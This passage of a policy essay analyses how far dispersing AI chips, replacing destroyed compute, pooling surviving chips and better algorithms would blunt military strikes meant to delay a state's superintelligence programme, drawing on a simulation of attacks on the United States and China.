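Twenty sites need 20 sets of power and cooling equipment, and people to maintain them. Epoch AI lists permits in different places and the local supply of skilled workers among the drawbacks of dispersal, even for a company working openly. A secret programme would also have more possible informants. If each site had 20 employees, and each employee independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 98 per cent. Most employees might know only about their own building, and a leak from one of them would lead to the loss of a twentieth of the programme's chips. But the people who buy the chips and run the network would know much more.

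An owner therefore has to trade speed against protection. With more sites, each is smaller and less conspicuous, but training is less efficient and more people know about the programme. Dispersal probably makes little sense for a state trying to win a close race to superintelligence, because a rival with one large cluster would finish sooner. It is more attractive to a state that has already lost its largest sites, or to one that wants to break a treaty while everyone else obeys it.

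### Work that needs no large cluster

A finished model is much easier to disperse than its training. Copying the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example to another site takes 160 seconds, which would be far too slow if repeated at every training step, but the owner has to do it only once. If a strike destroyed the cluster an hour later, the copy would survive. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a monitored data centre. That could work under an agreement, but an attacker cannot count on a hostile owner to keep only one copy.

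Running the model also needs little communication. Its 200 gigabytes fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s, which then receives and sends only text. A copy that wrote 100 words a second would produce about five kilobits a second, so a 10-gigabit link could carry the output of two million copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could limit the connections of a group of, say, 128 chips so that the group could run a model but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Such a limit would have to be strict, because methods that compress updates reduce the communication that training needs.

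If a strike destroyed four-fifths of the owner's chips, the rest could still run the same model, but only about a fifth as many copies of it. How much this helps the attacker depends on what it fears. A few copies might be enough to design a dangerous weapon. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe involves 10,000 copies doing research, which would take 80,000 chips if each copy ran on one eight-chip server. Those copies could be spread over hundreds of buildings, but destroying most of the chips would still slow the research.

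Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, can also use scattered chips. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The sites that generate attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for every update. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a project of this kind, used more than 800 machines, and that generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. As developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, they can spread more of the work over distant sites.

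Research can also continue on small clusters, since many experiments are separate jobs. Google's team used only thousands of real chips to test its new version of DiLoCo for systems of more than a million. But small experiments can mislead, and someone eventually has to try a method at full scale.

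## How long lost chips and chip factories would delay a programme

Dispersing chips protects some of them from attack, and an owner can replace the ones it loses. Suppose a country's stock of AI compute triples every year and a strike destroys 90 per cent of it. If the chips due after the strike still arrive on schedule, the country will return to its pre-strike level in about seven months. If it can add chips only in proportion to what survived, recovery will take a little over two years.

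### The arithmetic of replacement

Let the stock on the day of the strike be 1. Without a strike it would grow to 3ᵗ after t years, so deliveries in that time come to 3ᵗ − 1. If a strike destroys a share f and deliveries continue, the stock after t years is

(1 − f) + (3ᵗ − 1) = 3ᵗ − f

If f is 0.9, the stock returns to 1 when 3ᵗ = 1.9, after 0.58 years. If growth is instead proportional to the surviving stock, the stock is 0.1 × 3ᵗ, which takes 2.1 years to reach 1. That could happen if AI companies buy new chips with their earnings from the old ones.

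Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Another tripling would add 30 million within a year.

Recent growth may be a little slower. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the two recovery times would be about eight months and two and a half years. If the stock had been tripling each year but deliveries then stayed at the previous year's total, replacing the lost chips would take 16 months.

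As long as chip deliveries continue, destroying every chip instead of 90 per cent of them would lengthen the recovery by only about two weeks.

A programme's goal may also require more compute than the country had on the day of the strike. If it requires G times as much, and deliveries continue, the delay in years is

D = ln(1 + f/G) / ln 3

If a programme needs ten times as many chips as it has today, destroying 90 per cent of its current stock delays it by only about one month, because later deliveries are much larger than the loss. The table extends the calculation to attacks on chip production, on the assumption that production stays at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, with no repairs or substitutes.

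| Attack | Delay if the goal needs the old stock | Delay if it needs 3 times as much | Delay if it needs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of chips destroyed once | 7 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Deliveries cut by 90% | None | 21 months | 24 months |
| Both | 25 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| Both, and 90% of the chips still delivered are destroyed | 49 months | 50 months | 50 months |

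Cutting off deliveries doesn't delay a programme that already has all the chips it needs, but it badly delays one that is still growing. Destroying installed chips delays a fully equipped programme most and a growing one least. Doing both would delay a programme by about two years at any stage.

### A simulation of attacks on the United States and China

A simulation published in 2026 makes a similar calculation with more detailed inputs. It estimates how much later the United States or China would build an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and then a superintelligence, if an attack destroyed part of that country's compute.

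The author first set the amount of effective compute that each milestone would require. Effective compute counts better methods as extra chips, so if a new method trains the same model with half the arithmetic, every existing chip counts double.

The author then projected each country's compute, using Romeo Dean's forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on how chips are distributed among sites. In these projections, China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14 per cent at the start to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the author assumes that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

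The projection takes its software progress from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developers with more compute can run more experiments and so improve their methods faster. The author removed some compute from the projection and measured how much later each milestone arrived.

| Attack | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Large data centres only, with 50–90% of compute destroyed once | Very little delay |
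| Chip factories only | A longest delay nearly ten times as great, which shrinks the later the attack comes |
| Both | A similar longest delay, which shrinks more slowly |
| Both, with 90% of new compute also destroyed every month | A much longer delay |

No attack in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years. The author roughly estimates that attacks on compute in general would cause a delay of one to five years. That might be long enough for governments that want time to negotiate, as the supporters of MAIM do, but MIRI's plan could require a delay of decades.

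Repeated strikes work better than a single strike partly because additional compute has diminishing returns in research. A laboratory that loses half its chips can drop its least useful experiments, but after losing 90 per cent it has few unimportant experiments left to drop, so each further loss does more damage to its research. The attacker must keep striking before the owner can recover, as the Allies did in the later part of their bombing campaign against German oil. Each new strike on a nuclear power would again risk retaliation.

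The simulation takes the share of compute destroyed as an input and does not show that an attacker could destroy that much. The author expects a serious attack to involve at least several dozen targets, and considers a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible. China would have to hit more sites than the United States would in an attack on China, and its armed forces are less able to operate so far from home.

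### Why chip production is the closest thing to a bottleneck

Many countries can supply the land, buildings, power and cooling that a data centre needs, but advanced chips are much harder to replace. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on silicon wafers through hundreds of precise steps in clean rooms, using very expensive lithography machines. Packaging plants then join the finished processor to stacks of fast memory. Losing either stage would stop the supply of complete chips.

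Few plants can do this work to the standard AI chips require. The simulation's author estimates that losing the leading fabs and packaging plants would probably remove more than 90 per cent of new AI compute for years, even if the makers of lithography machines and memory were unharmed. Chip production shares two of the conditions that made German synthetic oil vulnerable, because it depends on a few plants and they are hard to move.

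Chips last much longer than fuel. When German fuel production fell, aircraft and tanks soon ran short. If chip production stopped tomorrow, the millions of chips already installed would keep working, and a programme that had enough of them could finish its training run. A shortage of new chips would therefore affect a programme's growth long before it affected work already under way.

An attack on chip production would cause the longest delay early on, when the programme still lacks most of the chips it will need, but at that stage there would be little evidence that the programme was dangerous. In the simulation, the delay from attacking factories levels off at about the time when powerful models would start to provide such evidence.

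The harm would also reach far beyond AI, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes processors for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers too. Customers all over the world would lose supplies because of a dispute over one country's AI project. An attack on American chip supplies would do much of its immediate damage to a third party, Taiwan, where most of TSMC's factories are.

China would also harm its own AI developers, who rely heavily on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled in. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips and the tools to make them, and the Trump administration later relaxed some of the restrictions. As long as China lacks the best tools, its own factories are unlikely to make up for the loss of TSMC. The United States can slow a Chinese programme less violently by tightening export controls.

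A war over Taiwan might damage chip production even if AI was not the reason for the war. Taiwan might disable its own factories to keep an invader from using them, or evacuate the engineers who run them. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, leaders who recognised the importance of advanced AI during such a war might order attacks on fabs and data centres, begin secret projects and leave little room for safety research or cooperation. The essay also suggests that the two sides might sabotage each other so heavily that AI arrived later. It adds that the length of any delay is uncertain because a settlement might give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology.

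### Pooling the chips that survive

After an attack, a government could take chips from other users and give them to its leading AI project. Many would be available, because the leading developers use only part of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the world total in December 2025 and used only about half of that for research.

Suppose a country's leading developer has 15 per cent of the national stock and devotes half of that to research. Its research then uses 7.5 per cent of the country's compute. An attack destroys 90 per cent of everyone's chips, and the government gives the developer nine-tenths of the remainder, all for research. Measured against the old national stock, the developer now has

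0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent

This is a fifth more research compute than the project had before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy about 92 per cent of the country's chips just to return it to that level.

The simulation makes the same assumption, that the leading project receives nine-tenths of the surviving chips and uses them all for research. Pooling chips this way almost cancels the delay from an attack on both data centres and chip factories. After some attacks on factories alone, the leading project gets ahead of its original schedule. China might, for instance, blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but alarm the US government into giving one laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

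This probably overstates how easily a government could pool its chips. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon need different software, and the surviving chips might be scattered over many sites with slow links between them. Businesses and public services that depended on those chips would also lose them. But a government would have few owners to deal with, and ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

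A government could also pool its chips before any attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the American think tank CSIS, expects China to do so to narrow the gap with the United States. China would concentrate its resources in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory could come close to American ones. It would then have fewer other chips to reassign after a strike, and its largest clusters would be more attractive targets.

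Market growth could have a similar effect in the United States. Epoch AI thinks the share of compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic could rise significantly in the next few years. If one developer already used 60 per cent of the country's compute for research, any attack that destroyed more than a third of all chips would leave it with less compute than before, even if the surviving chips were pooled to the same degree.

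### Better methods as a substitute for chips

Better methods can also make up for lost chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arithmetic needed for a given result falls threefold every year. At that rate, a programme left with a tenth of its chips could match what its original stock could do before the loss after 2.1 years, without any new chips. If the surviving stock also tripled each year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, and recovery would take just over one year.

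The same improvements would have happened without an attack, so they do not cancel its effect altogether. They mainly shorten the time needed to make up a given loss. In this example, the ninefold growth cuts the delay from about two years to about one.

That calculation overstates the owner's progress after an attack because it treats software progress as independent of compute. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so losing chips would mean they could run fewer experiments. The simulation therefore links software progress to compute. The strength of that link is uncertain, so the estimated delay could be too long or too short.

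Progress could be far faster if AI systems automated the research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that better methods would raise effective compute about a million-fold in the first year after full automation, if a company tried to go as fast as possible. At a steady pace, that would be a tenfold gain every two months, enough to offset the loss of 90 per cent of the company's chips. But the AI researchers would run on those same chips. After such a loss, the company could run only about a tenth as many of them, so the delay would be much longer than two months.

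The simulation's three-year limit also depends on an intelligence recursion of this kind. If such a recursion is unrealistic, lost chips could delay a programme for longer. But the rival would then be less likely to gain a sudden and overwhelming lead, so an attacker would have less reason to strike.

### How far to trust the estimates

The simulation assumes that the owner keeps racing no matter how much it has to sacrifice. The table lists this and other important assumptions, and shows how the delay would change if each one is too favourable to the side it helps.

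| Assumption | Side it favours | If it is too optimistic, the real delay is |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps building at the planned pace | Owner | Longer |
| Investors or the government keep paying | Owner | Longer |
| Staff and power supplies are unharmed | Owner | Longer |
| The state can quickly pool its surviving chips | Owner | Longer |
| The attacker destroys the intended share of compute | Attacker | Shorter |

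Whether a government keeps building after a strike is a political decision, and past cases differ. Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after losing Osirak, while Syria apparently gave up. A government that believed superintelligence was close would have an unusually strong reason to continue. It might still stop if it feared a wider war or could get the attacker to accept the same limits.

Paying for replacements is a more practical problem. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt, replacing 90 per cent of that capacity would cost about $340 billion. Private investors might refuse to pay for sites that an enemy had promised to bomb, and insurers might refuse to cover them. According to the simulation, attacks would discourage private funding, but it leaves open whether the government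 would step in.

Limited attacks do not scare off every investor. Some were still willing to invest in the Gulf after the strikes on AWS, and the Modern War Institute reports that security concerns in the Middle East have not fully deterred investors, who are putting money into Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments are committing to data centres of several gigawatts. But neither example involves a country losing most of its compute. State backing would matter far more after an attack on that scale.

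Waiting for electricity could delay rebuilding even if money and chips were available. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), how quickly a new data centre gets electricity affects its profits more than energy prices or tax breaks do. It estimates that starting a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Owners therefore have a strong reason to hurry, but even in peacetime they face long waits for permits and grid connections. The seven-month recovery depends on new sites opening on time, with enough electricity and staff to run them. It does not depend on repairing the bombed sites, which could be slow, judging by how long AWS's repairs have taken.

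If an attacker did destroy 90 per cent of a country's compute, the delay might therefore be longer than the simulation indicates. However, the assumption that an attack would destroy this much favours the attacker and is the hardest to satisfy. In 1991 the coalition had almost complete control of the air over Iraq, yet its target list included fewer than half of the country's nuclear sites. An attack meant to destroy 90 per cent of a rival's chips might destroy far less.

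Other estimates differ mainly because they concern different questions. Delaney puts the chance of a delay of at least six months at 60 per cent if China feared being left nearly powerless, which is compatible with the simulation. MIRI estimates a decade or more, but for a world that has already dismantled its AI chips and chip factories. Neither is an independent test of how long a country would take to recover from bombing alone.

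Time gained by a strike might also be less useful than the same amount of time gained by an agreement. The simulation's author expects the owner to move its project into hardened, dispersed sites under military or intelligence supervision, and to prioritise AI capabilities that could defeat the attacker. Researchers would then have more time to make the system safe, but their government would press them to make it powerful first.
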